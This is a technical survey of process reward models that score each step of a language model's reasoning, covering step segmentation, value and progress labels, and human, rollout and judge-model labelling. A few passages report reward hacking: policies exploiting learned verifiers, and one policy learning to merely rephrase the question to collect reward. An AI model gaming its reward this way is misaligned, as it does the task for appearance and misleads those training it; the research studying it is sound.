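# Process reward models for long chain-of-thought reasoning

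## What a process reward model scores, and how long reasoning differs from short solutions

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a language model's written reasoning. Researchers first built PRMs for mathematics, where one mistake partway through a solution can invalidate everything after it, and later extended them to computer code, images and software agents. Most PRMs learned from short, tidy solutions. Since late 2024, the strongest language models have written long, exploratory reasoning, including false starts, before giving an answer. This reasoning differs greatly from a typical PRM's training data, so it is unclear whether the scores are still meaningful.

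### Policies, prefixes and scores

The *policy* is the language model that writes the reasoning being judged. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions and a policy is a rule for choosing the next action. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats each step of a written solution as one action. The policy receives the problem and the steps so far, together called the *prefix*, and produces the next step. The complete sequence of steps for one problem is the *trace*, or trajectory.

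Write $x$ for the problem and $s_1, \dots, s_T$ for the steps. A PRM is then a function that takes a prefix and the step that follows it, and returns a number:

$$r_t = R\big((x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}),\, s_t\big), \qquad 0 < r_t < 1.$$

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the common form of a PRM as $r_t = \sigma(f(x, s_{1:t}))$, where $f$ is a neural network and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula includes nothing after step $t$, so a PRM of this kind scores the third step without access to the fifth, even if the fifth retracts the third. Some newer designs relax this restriction. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also gives the verifier the final answer that the reasoning led to.

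An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the whole solution, $R_{\text{out}}(x, s_1, \dots, s_T)$, and is trained only on whether each solution's final answer was right. Those labels take almost no effort to produce when a program can check the answer. Training a PRM requires a label for every step, which is much harder to obtain. Both kinds of model are called *verifiers*.

Verifiers have three main uses. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N complete answers and the verifier's scores determine which one to keep. In guided search, the policy proposes several candidates for the next step and continues from the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the scores serve as rewards, so training makes high-scoring steps more likely.

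### Why researchers began to score steps

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether feedback on reasoning achieves anything that feedback on answers does not. They used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems that the policy gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step. Trace errors are easy to miss because the final answer is right. For example, one policy correctly worked out how many face masks a man uses every two days, but wrote that "there are 2 days in a day".

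Two policies had nearly the same final-answer error but very different trace errors. The policy that learned by imitating human solutions had a final-answer error of 22.3% and a trace error of 11.4%, while the one that learned only from whether its answers were right had 23.5% and 19.8%. Verifiers reduced both kinds of error. When an ORM chose among 96 solutions from the imitating policy, trace error fell to 4.4%. With a PRM it fell to 3.5%, but the difference between the two verifiers is well within the disagreement between annotators.

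The PRM did little better than the ORM, and Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason. Their ORM also produced a prediction after each step, and these predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The ORM had apparently learned to recognise correct steps, perhaps because that is easier than working out the answer internally. They warned that this might hold only in domains like school mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely produces the right answer.

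*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made the case for PRMs much stronger. The OpenAI team used harder competition problems, from the MATH dataset, and collected about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions, compared with 1,560 labelled solutions in the DeepMind study. They released the labels as PRM800K, which many later PRMs have used for training. Choosing among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, their PRM picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat both an ORM and majority voting (taking the most common answer), and its lead grew with the number of solutions. Because the PRM and ORM had been trained on quite different data, the team repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, where the large PRM provided the labels in place of humans, and step feedback again gave better results.

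Lightman and colleagues explained the advantage in terms of credit assignment, which means working out which steps caused the result. A wrong final answer shows only that there is an error somewhere, which is very little information on hard problems, where most attempts contain one. A step label shows where the error is. They also made a safety argument that rewarding steps people endorse should produce reasoning people can follow, while a policy rewarded only for outcomes may learn to exploit the reward.

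The study was large, but its solutions were all written in much the same way. At each model size, a single fixed policy wrote all of them, after being trained to put each step on its own line. The labels also stopped at the first wrong step, so the PRM learned nothing about what might follow a mistake. On recent school and competition exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, selection by the PRM gave 72.9% right answers, against 63.8% for the ORM. The verifiers had not seen these questions before, but the solutions were written in the same way as the ones they were trained on.

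### How reasoning models write

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely known *reasoning model*. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how reinforcement learning taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when the current one fails. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning and showed users only a summary, so outside researchers had little to study.

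That changed in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a family of reasoning models whose traces anyone could read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained the first of them, R1-Zero. On each problem, the policy received one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in separately marked blocks, but none for the quality of individual steps. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole of the reasoning plus the answer as a single action, with one reward at the end. DeepSeek kept learned verifiers, including PRMs, out of this training because it had found that policies learn to exploit them.

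Under that reward, the traces grew steadily longer, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. The finished R1 model averaged 8,793 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per contest problem, while GPT-4o's entire output on the same problems averaged 711. Reinforcement learning was not the only source of R1's style. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a detailed study of its traces, notes that the later training stages also included filtered examples, some of which people had corrected by hand.

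The output of such a model has two parts. The *thinking trajectory* is the long exploratory reasoning, and the *final response* is the short, orderly solution that follows it. Final responses look much like the solutions in PRM800K, but thinking trajectories differ from those solutions in behaviour as well as length. Chain of thought is the usual name for step-by-step written reasoning, and *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) defines long chain of thought partly by what the policy does: it explores several paths, returns to an earlier point when one fails, and finds and repairs its own errors. In this kind of repair, called *self-correction*, a later step identifies and fixes an earlier mistake in the same trace.

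*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* divides these trajectories into stages, based on manual inspection and 400 annotated examples. R1 first restates the problem. In the "bloom" cycle, usually the longest, it breaks the problem into parts and reaches an interim answer. It then goes through any number of reconstruction cycles, in which it reconsiders its work from the bloom cycle, before making a final decision. In some reconstructions, R1 takes a new approach and follows it to the end. In others, it repeats an earlier check, which the study calls rumination, or starts on a new idea and drops it within a line or two.

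In one of its examples, R1 had to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table if three of them insist on sitting together. It got the right answer, 720, in its first cycle but kept reworking the problem. It fixed one person's seat and got 240, considered which number was correct, returned to 240 several cycles later, abandoned a partly remembered formula, and reached 480 in its twentieth cycle.

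Zou and colleagues give a subtler example, from a physics problem about the measurement error in the energy stored by two capacitors. The policy first combined the errors by one accepted method and got 4.33 picofarads. It then tried another, possibly cleaner method, got 6 picofarads, and based its answer on that figure. The final response contains only the second calculation, although the first was also valid. Zou and colleagues list this kind of branching as a feature of thinking trajectories, along with weaker coherence, such as suppositions that the policy never resolves and subgoals that it sets twice.

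Backtracking is not reliably a good or a bad sign in a reasoning trace. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted words that signal rethinking and found fewer backtracks in correct traces than in incorrect ones, for every model and benchmark it covered. Timing also seems to matter. In 6,000 traces that the small open model Qwen3-8B wrote for AIME problems, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, found that a single early repair often goes with a right answer, while wrong traces more often contain repeated serious retractions, clustered late in the trace. Reasoning models correct themselves and test hypotheses more than ordinary models do, but *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that these are not the behaviours most closely associated with correctness. These findings are all correlations, and hard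 problems probably cause both more backtracking and more wrong answers. Still, a verifier that scored every "wait" the same way would either penalise useful repairs or often reward a policy that is making no progress.

A line of reasoning can still be valuable after the policy abandons it. *ARBOR* (2026), a study of where long traces fail, found that policies often return to a branch they have dropped, about 20% of the time on some tasks and about 70% on others. Between a sixth and a third of failed traces contained a complete correct solution that the policy later abandoned. A label based on the final answer marks the whole trace as a failure, including the correct solution.

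Early PRMs assumed that the steps after a mistake are also wrong. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) observes that this is usually true in short solutions, because the policy builds on the mistake and does not go back. A verifier for short solutions therefore only has to recognise correct steps that follow correct steps, and the first wrong step. Long traces can also contain steps that correct an earlier error, which the verifier has to recognise too. Three open PRMs tested in the paper were all less accurate on correct solutions that contained a corrected mistake.

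### A six-step example

For example, suppose a policy is asked to find the sum of the integers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5, and it writes this trace.

- **Step 1.** The multiples of 3 sum to 1683.
- **Step 2.** The multiples of 5 sum to 1050.
- **Step 3.** The total is 2733.
- **Step 4.** So the answer looks like 2733.
- **Step 5.** Wait, the multiples of 15 were counted twice, and they sum to 315.
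- **Step 6.** 2733 − 315 = 2418.

The answer, 2418, is correct. A final response written from this trace would probably just give the three sums, add the first two and subtract the third, and none of its lines would deserve a low PRM score. The trace itself is harder to score. Steps 1 and 2 are correct and useful. Step 3 correctly adds 1683 and 1050 to get 2733, but mistakes that number for the total the problem asks for. Step 4 repeats this mistake with a hint of doubt, but makes no new one.

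Step 5 is true and corrects the solution, but it follows two false steps. The PRM of Uesato and colleagues learned to predict whether all the steps so far are correct. Steps 3 to 6 all fail that standard, so the line with the right answer gets a low score. Scoring each step only on its own merits avoids that result, but then it is unclear how much step 3 should lose for an error that the policy repaired two lines later, or whether step 4 should lose anything.

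## Deciding what a step is and what its score means

How much to lower the scores of steps 3 and 4 depends on where the designers of a PRM decide one step ends and the next begins, and on what quantity they decide the score stands for. They make both decisions before collecting any labels, and neither has a standard answer. *TRACES* (2026), a study of how to stop a reasoning model early, lists the ways researchers divide traces into steps and finds no consensus on what a reasoning step is.

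### Where to cut

Most researchers split reasoning into steps at blank lines. Reasoning models put blank lines between their paragraphs without prompting, so the rule requires no extra work and applies to any model's output. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) supports the rule with evidence from PRM800K, where line breaks often coincide with a move from one subgoal to the next, but acknowledges that few researchers have tested it directly. PRM800K is also a favourable case, because its solutions have one step per line.

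Traces from reasoning models are much more fragmented. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that under the blank-line rule, most open reasoning models produce over 150 steps per trace, of only about 30 tokens each. Many of these fragments give a verifier nothing to judge. In an example from an ordinary model, "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" is one step and the equation it introduces is the next. Labelling so many steps also takes a lot of compute. At 16 sampled continuations per label, a trace of 150 steps requires 2,400 continuations, each of which may run to thousands of tokens. In *StepWiser*, labelling solutions that averaged fewer than seven steps took about 14 days on eight A100 processors.

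Some simple adjustments limit the number of steps. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) cuts at a blank line only if a sentence has just ended, which works better for code and algebra. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) merges neighbouring steps when a trace has more than 100, and *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cuts after a set number of tokens, using a higher number for long responses. But a boundary chosen by counting can fall in the middle of an argument, and a merged step can contain both a mistake and its correction.

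*AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead cut where the policy was unsure what to write next. It recorded the probability that the policy gave to each token it wrote, and ended a step at each of the least probable 2% of tokens. Only 2.7% of the cuts fell on line breaks. Mathematical expressions made up 3.85% of the tokens but received 21% of the cuts, so many steps ended at a real decision, such as the result of a calculation. Labelling took less than 70% as much compute as for two earlier PRMs, partly because it used a single policy and fewer continuations. The saving would be smaller on long traces, since cutting at 2% of tokens would still make about 176 cuts in R1's average trace on a contest problem.

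Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More Bang for the Buck*, used entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens $v$:

$$H_t = -\sum_v P_t(v)\log P_t(v).$$

Wherever $H_t$ exceeded 1.0, their method ended the step and continued from each of the two most likely tokens, producing a tree of solutions for each problem. Many branches began at words such as "then", "if" and "so". The largest PRM trained on these trees, EDU-PRM-72B, was tested on ProcessBench, a set of solutions whose first errors were marked by people. It judged 88.4% of the MATH solutions correctly, compared with 87.8% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on far more data. But these scores are for judgments of whole solutions, so they give little evidence about whether the steps ended in sensible places. EDU-PRM also beat two older methods that Cao and colleagues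 retrained on the same problems, though it differs from them in how it samples solutions as well as in where it divides them into steps.

Liu and colleagues tested this more directly. Their PRMs chose among 64 answers using scores read either at low-confidence points or at five random points. One PRM chose correctly 90.5% of the time with low-confidence points and 90.2% with random ones. The other chose correctly 85.8% and 87.0% of the time, respectively. Where the scores are read therefore seems to matter little on short solutions. Both conditions used the same training steps, so cutting at low-confidence points may still have helped during training.

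Splitting a trace by confidence or entropy requires the policy's token probabilities, which outsiders cannot get for a model whose reasoning is hidden. They could use another model's probabilities instead, but the cuts would fall in different places. The number of steps also grows with the length of the trace unless researchers limit it. *PRPO* (2026) limits it by keeping only the highest entropy peaks and requiring a minimum distance between them.

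Larger units avoid most of the fragmentation. Xiong and colleagues taught the policy to mark its own boundaries. They wrote rules that give each chunk a single purpose, such as setting up an equation, and had a larger language model split correct solutions by those rules. They discarded any output that altered the text and fine-tuned the policy on the rest. That check matters because, according to *Reasoning Jury*, language models may rewrite long traces while splitting them, and they split them differently on each attempt. For the smaller of two policies, the average number of steps fell from 9.6 to 6.0, with no loss of accuracy. Verifiers trained by reinforcement learning on the new chunks scored 36.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 32.4 for blank-line steps, but the new chunks did not help verifiers trained with ordinary supervised learning. Xiong and colleagues expected the method to help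 more with reasoning models, but did not have the computing resources to test this.

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, used still larger units, called episodes. They studied a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, and started a new episode wherever "Wait" or "Alternatively" interrupted the reasoning. A long trace might then have around 40 episodes, which is far more manageable than hundreds of lines, but each score is less precise. The six-step trace becomes two episodes, and a single score for steps 1 to 4 has to cover two correct sums and a double count. The rule also misses any change of direction that the policy makes without one of the chosen words.

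*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) starts with small steps and merges them later. A language model judges each step, and neighbouring steps with the same verdict become one "thought". In the six-step trace, steps 1 and 2 would form a correct thought, steps 3 and 4 an incorrect one, and steps 5 and 6 another correct one, because the method treats the step that notices an error as correct. Each thought earns one reward, however many steps it contains, so a policy can't earn more by adding steps to a correct thought. But the boundaries between thoughts depend on the step verdicts, which He and colleagues report are considerably unstable.

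Better step boundaries may not be enough to make step rewards useful. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes experiments that divided reasoning into steps by sentences, line breaks or explicit tags, combined with several kinds of step reward. No combination gave a useful training signal at any of three model sizes. Even when a plausible reward existed, it was specific to the task, and one suited to linear algebra was quite different from one suited to logical inference.

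### Four meanings of a score

A step score can represent at least four things: logical correctness, value, progress or usefulness. Their definitions use $h_t = (x, s_1, \dots, s_t)$, which is the problem $x$ together with the first $t$ steps.

*Logical correctness* is about whether the reasoning is sound. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, call a step wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. They give labels to prefixes instead of single steps, because it is unclear what it means for a step to be correct when it builds on an error. Let $c_t = 1$ if $h_t$ contains no error and $c_t = 0$ if it does. Then

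$$c_{t+1} \le c_t,$$

since adding more steps cannot remove an error from the text. Jia and colleagues state this definition for reasoning without self-correction. Traces with repaired mistakes need further labelling rules.

*Value* is the chance that a particular policy $\pi$ will reach the right answer from a given point. It comes in two forms:

$$Q^{\pi}(h_{t-1}, s_t) = \Pr\big(\pi \text{ reaches the right answer} \mid h_{t-1}, s_t\big),$$

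$$V^{\pi}(h_{t-1}) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\big[Q^{\pi}(h_{t-1}, s)\big].$$

$Q$ is the chance of success after step $s_t$. $V$ is the chance of success before that step, averaged over the steps $\pi$ might write at that point. Researchers usually estimate both by sampling continuations.

*Progress* is the change in value that a step brings about, which reinforcement-learning researchers call its advantage:

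$$A^{\pi}(h_{t-1}, s_t) = Q^{\pi}(h_{t-1}, s_t) - V^{\pi}(h_{t-1}).$$

Adding step $s_t$ to $h_{t-1}$ gives $h_t$, so $Q^{\pi}(h_{t-1}, s_t)$ equals $V^{\pi}(h_t)$. Progress is therefore the value after the step minus the value before it.

*Usefulness* is a step's contribution to the eventual solution, and there is no agreed formula for it. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* credits a step only if it raises the model's log-probability of the correct answer above its highest value at any earlier step, so a redundant step gets zero. For traces with wrong answers, He and colleagues instead match the thinking trajectory against the final response and penalise only the thoughts that the response relies on.

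These four quantities can easily differ for the same step. A step that restates the problem is logically correct but usually useless. In the six-step trace, step 3 is wrong, but the subtraction in step 6 depends on the number from step 3.

*PACR* (2025) uses a substitute for value that doesn't require sampling whole continuations. It appends a phrase such as "So the final answer is" after each step and measures the probability that the policy then gives to the known right answer. This measures how well the policy would do if it had to answer immediately, rather than if it could continue reasoning. If forced to answer after step 4, the policy would probably answer 2733, even if it would have noticed the double count one line later.

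### Measuring progress with a second policy

Before 2024, most automatically labelled PRMs predicted value. As rewards in reinforcement learning, they improved on ORMs by only 1–2%. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argued that value was the wrong target because it mixes the merit of a step with the merit of everything before it. They illustrated this with beam search, which keeps only the few highest-scoring prefixes at each stage. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising prefix, and another raises it by 0.20 from a poor one. The harmful step can still have the higher value, and the search then keeps it and discards the helpful one.

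Setlur and colleagues therefore added progress to the score, but they measured it under a separate policy $\mu$, which they call the prover. The combined score is

$$Q^{\pi}(h_{t-1}, s_t) + \alpha A^{\mu}(h_{t-1}, s_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy they want to improve and $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress. Using $\pi$ as its own prover adds nothing in reinforcement learning, because standard methods already work out $\pi$'s advantages from the final rewards, and the resulting update is the same. It does not help a weak policy's search either. If $\pi$ almost never solves a problem, its value is close to 0 before and after nearly every step, so its progress is also close to 0. Any other very weak prover has the same problem.

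A very strong prover is also uninformative if it can solve the problem from almost any prefix, because its value then stays close to 1 whether the latest step was a breakthrough, a restatement of the question or a mistake it can easily undo. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a policy with a strong prover's value, without subtracting the value before the step, the policy learned to do nothing but rephrase the question.

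A good prover has to show clear differences between the steps that $\pi$ might take, without ranking them too differently from $\pi$ itself. Setlur and colleagues proved a version of this for an idealised setting, and suggested best-of-$K$ policies as a starting point. Such a policy samples $K$ answers from $\pi$ and succeeds if any of them is right, assuming that it can recognise the right one:

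$$Q^{\text{best-of-}K} = 1 - (1 - Q^{\pi})^K.$$

For example, suppose a step raises $\pi$'s chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3. Its progress is 0.32 under best-of-2 and 0.42 under best-of-4, but only 0.03 under best-of-32, which would almost certainly have succeeded without the step. In Setlur and colleagues' search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, best-of-4 was also a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32.

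They tested the method on MATH problems with Google's Gemma models, at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Beam search with the combined score was more than 8% more accurate than using an ORM to choose among complete solutions. It matched the ORM's best-of-128 accuracy with a tenth of the compute for the two smaller models and a fifth for the largest, although the paper's abstract gives a smaller saving of 1.5 to 5 times. Part of that gain could come from beam search itself, but beam search guided by value alone needed about eight times as much compute as it did with the combined score, which suggests that including progress helped.

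In reinforcement learning, training with the combined score gave over 7% higher accuracy than training with outcome rewards alone, and needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples. The strongest model was not always the best prover. In search, the 27-billion-parameter model benefited more from the 9-billion-parameter prover than from acting as its own prover, and in reinforcement learning the smallest model was the best prover for both policies tested.

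These experiments used ordinary solutions with one step per line. Qu and colleagues, a group that includes some of the same researchers, extended the idea to long traces by measuring progress over whole episodes. Their prover is the same model, told that its time is up and made to answer. In traces with 6 to 10 episodes, accuracy rose with each one. In traces with 41 to 45, further episodes often didn't improve the answer and sometimes made it worse. Some of those episodes may still have been useful, because a prover that must answer immediately can't measure the value of exploration that helps only after more reasoning.

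It is less clear whether progress labels also help a verifier find errors. Xiong and colleagues trained verifiers on three kinds of label. One marked a step as good if any of its 16 continuations succeeded, while the other two took the change in success rate into account. A 7-billion-parameter verifier that reasons before each verdict scored 53.8 on ProcessBench with the first kind of label, and 61.9 and 60.5 with the progress-based kinds. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 36.1 with the first kind, and 34.8 and 36.2 with the others, so progress gave no clear benefit. ProcessBench measures logical correctness, which none of these labels captures directly.

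### The same step under two policies

The six-step trace shows how much these scores depend on the policy. Suppose two policies each continue it eight times from the end of step 4, where the text gives the answer as 2733. A weak corrector, which rarely corrects its own mistakes, reaches the correct answer of 2418 in one continuation, while a strong corrector, which usually does, reaches it in seven. The estimated value after step 4 is then 0.125 for the weak corrector and 0.875 for the strong one. Logical correctness is the same for both, because the text they continue contains the same double count. Liu and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues both labeled a step good if at least one continuation succeeded. Under that rule, step 4 counts as good with either policy.

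Now suppose that both policies are certain to succeed after step 5, which points out the double count. The progress of step 5 is

$$1 - 0.125 = +0.875 \quad \text{for the weak corrector},$$

$$1 - 0.875 = +0.125 \quad \text{for the strong corrector}.$$

The same sentence earns seven times as much credit under the weak corrector, because the strong corrector would probably have found the mistake anyway. For the same reason, errors are harder to see under the strong corrector. Value cannot exceed 1, so steps 3 and 4 together lowered the strong corrector's chance of success by at most 0.125, but could have lowered the weak corrector's by as much as 0.875. As policies get better at repairing mistakes, a drop in value becomes a less reliable sign of where the mistakes are, which is a particular problem for reasoning models.

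Unlike correctness labels, value and progress labels are specific to a policy. Jia and colleagues criticise labels from sampled continuations because these labels depend on the text that follows a step and on the policy that writes that text. This dependence is useful in guided search, which looks for the prefix from which the current policy is most likely to succeed. It becomes a problem when the labels come from one policy and the verifier scores another policy's steps.

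Liu and colleagues found some evidence that the source of the labels matters. They trained the same base model as a verifier twice, once on traces and labels from a weaker policy and once on those from a stronger one. The verifier trained on the stronger policy's data was worse at choosing among 64 answers in all four tests, even when the stronger policy had written the answers, so a simple mismatch between policies cannot explain the result. Because the traces changed along with the labels, it is unclear which made the difference.

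## Getting step labels from people, sampled continuations and formal checkers

To get a step label that doesn't depend on any policy, someone has to read the step and judge its reasoning. People labeled the steps in PRM800K this way. Researchers have since found cheaper sources of labels, each with its own errors.

### Human annotators

Lightman and colleagues asked annotators to mark each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to check. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution. Everything else is negative, including steps that are true but unreasonable. The annotators saw the right final answer but no reference solution. Seeing one might have biased them towards a particular method.

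At first, the annotators compared several candidates for each next step and wrote their own if all of them were bad. This method was slow because many candidates were nearly identical and some solutions had long runs of neutral steps. It produced only about 5% of the data. For the rest, annotators read one complete solution at a time and stopped at the first negative step.

The team used its current PRM to score many candidate solutions and showed annotators the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, since the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. It then retrained the PRM on the new labels, repeating this process for ten rounds in all. In a smaller simulation, where a large PRM labeled the steps instead of people, this selection needed about 2.6 times less data than random selection for the same result. It also skewed the dataset toward wrong answers, with only 13% of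 the solutions from these rounds reaching the right one.

To qualify, an annotator had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. This was only the minimum for admission, and the team kept slipping in test questions afterward and removed annotators whose work got worse. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, therefore read too much into the threshold when they infer that up to a quarter of the final labels may be wrong.

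### Sampled continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with a language model and an answer key. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, which is value in the sense of the previous section. Their procedure for labelling step $t$ is:

1. Cut the solution off after step $t$.
2. Have a language model, the *completer*, continue from there $N$ times, each time to a final answer $a_j$.
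3. Compare each $a_j$ with the known right answer $a^*$.
4. Turn the comparisons into a hard or a soft label:

$$y_t^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*].$$

Both kinds of label are called *rollout labels* because a rollout is a continuation sampled to the end. With a 7-billion-parameter completer and $N = 8$, Wang and colleagues labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. On MATH, a PRM trained on these labels chose among answers better than one trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having four times as much data, and to the fact that GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K while the test solutions came from open models.

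They also labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand to check the method. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer were right 86% of the time at $N = 4$ but became less accurate with more samples, while soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones. Completers did markedly worse when their training data left out the problems being labelled, so the method probably works less well on unfamiliar problems.

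The number of continuations grows with the number of steps, because every step needs its own $N$. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced it with OmegaPRM, an algorithm that looks only for the first error. It takes a solution with a wrong answer and samples $k$ continuations from the midpoint. If any of them reaches the correct answer, the algorithm treats the first half as sound and searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half. For $M$ steps this takes about $k \log_2 M$ continuations instead of $kM$. With $k = 8$, that is 32 instead of 128 for 16 steps, and about 64 instead of 1,200 for 150 steps.

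OmegaPRM also stores its continuations in a tree and runs new searches on the ones that went wrong. With the same compute, Luo and colleagues collected 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from labelling every step. Most of this 75-fold gain must come from reusing continuations, since the search cuts the work only fourfold for solutions split into 16 pieces.

The effect on accuracy was much smaller. Google's Gemini Pro solved 51% of MATH test problems with one attempt each and 69.4% with a vote among 64 answers weighted by OmegaPRM's scores. But an unweighted vote solved 67.2%, and a vote weighted by scores from a PRM trained on PRM800K solved 67.6%.

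Binary search assumes that no continuation succeeds once the prefix contains a mistake, but long traces often violate this assumption. Suppose the six-step trace had ended at step 4 with the wrong answer, 2733. Continuations from the end of step 2 succeed, so the search moves on to step 3, where the policy mistakes the sum for the answer. If just one continuation from there corrects the double count, the search labels step 3 correct and step 4 the first error, even though step 4 only repeats the number. The tree search also gives lower priority to long continuations. At Luo and colleagues' settings, a continuation as long as R1's average contest trace would have its priority score multiplied by about 0.16.

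### How often eight samples give the wrong label

Rollout labels can be wrong in two ways. Suppose first that the prefix is sound but the problem is hard, so that each continuation succeeds with probability 0.3. The chance that all eight fail is

$$0.7^8 \approx 0.058,$$

so the hard label marks a good step as wrong about 6% of the time. Now suppose that the prefix contains a mistake, which the completer notices and repairs in 40% of its continuations. The chance that at least one of the eight succeeds is

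$$1 - 0.6^8 \approx 0.983,$$

so the label marks a bad step as right about 98% of the time.

The one-success rule therefore forgives a completer that often fails, but not one that sometimes repairs mistakes. Even rare repairs are enough to cause errors, as the chance of at least one success shows:

| Success rate of one continuation | 4 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
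| 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.997 |
| 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.98 | over 0.999 |

These numbers are the chance that a prefix is marked as right, so more samples make the labels more accurate for sound prefixes but less accurate for flawed ones. This fits the drop in accuracy that Wang and colleagues saw above four samples, which they also attributed to bad steps being marked as right. In the six-step trace, the weak corrector reached the right answer in one continuation in eight after step 4. If that is its true rate, the rule still marks step 4 as right about 66% of the time.

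A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. If a step needs at least four successes out of eight, the sound step in the example passes 19% of the time and the flawed step 41%. The flawed step has the higher success rate, so it is more likely to pass at any threshold, and its soft label is also higher on average.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes both errors, and attributes the bad steps marked as right to later self-correction. *SCAN* (2025), a study of how to clean up rollout labels, blames the noise mainly on the limits of the completer. A stronger completer would fail less often from sound prefixes, but if it is a reasoning model, it would also repair more mistakes, so more bad steps would be marked as right. Wang and colleagues got better labels from larger completers, but those models wrote short solutions, in which a policy rarely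 corrects an earlier mistake.

### Judge models and consensus filtering

Another option is to have a language model read the solution and judge each step, as an annotator would. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares this with human labels and sampled continuations. While building Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the team labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with eight continuations per step and once with a 72-billion-parameter judge, and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each set of labels. They trained a third PRM on PRM800K, which has human labels.

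Each PRM was tested on choosing among eight answers and on ProcessBench, which scores a PRM by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

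The human labels did best at finding errors, with less than a third of the data. The order was reversed for choosing answers, but those differences were small, and a majority vote scored 66.2.

The detailed results are consistent with both kinds of rollout error. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, the PRM trained on Zhang and colleagues' rollout labels accepted only 54% of the correct solutions, compared with 95% for the judge-trained PRM. We would expect this if many sound steps in its training data had been marked wrong because the completer could not finish the problem. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's published labels had the opposite problem, accepting 95% of the correct solutions but finding the first error in only 4% of the flawed ones. On ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, the Math-Shepherd PRM found 3.8% of the errors, compared with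 38.2% for the PRM trained on PRM800K.

Judges mostly err by missing mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues tested their judge on Omni-MATH, it accepted 91% of the correct solutions but found only 37% of the first errors. Since judges and continuations fail differently, the team tried *consensus filtering*, which keeps a solution only if both methods place the first error at the same step. A PRM trained on the roughly 40% of solutions that were kept did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the continuation labels. The 7-billion-parameter PRM that the team released, trained on a larger filtered set, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for the judge that helped label its data.

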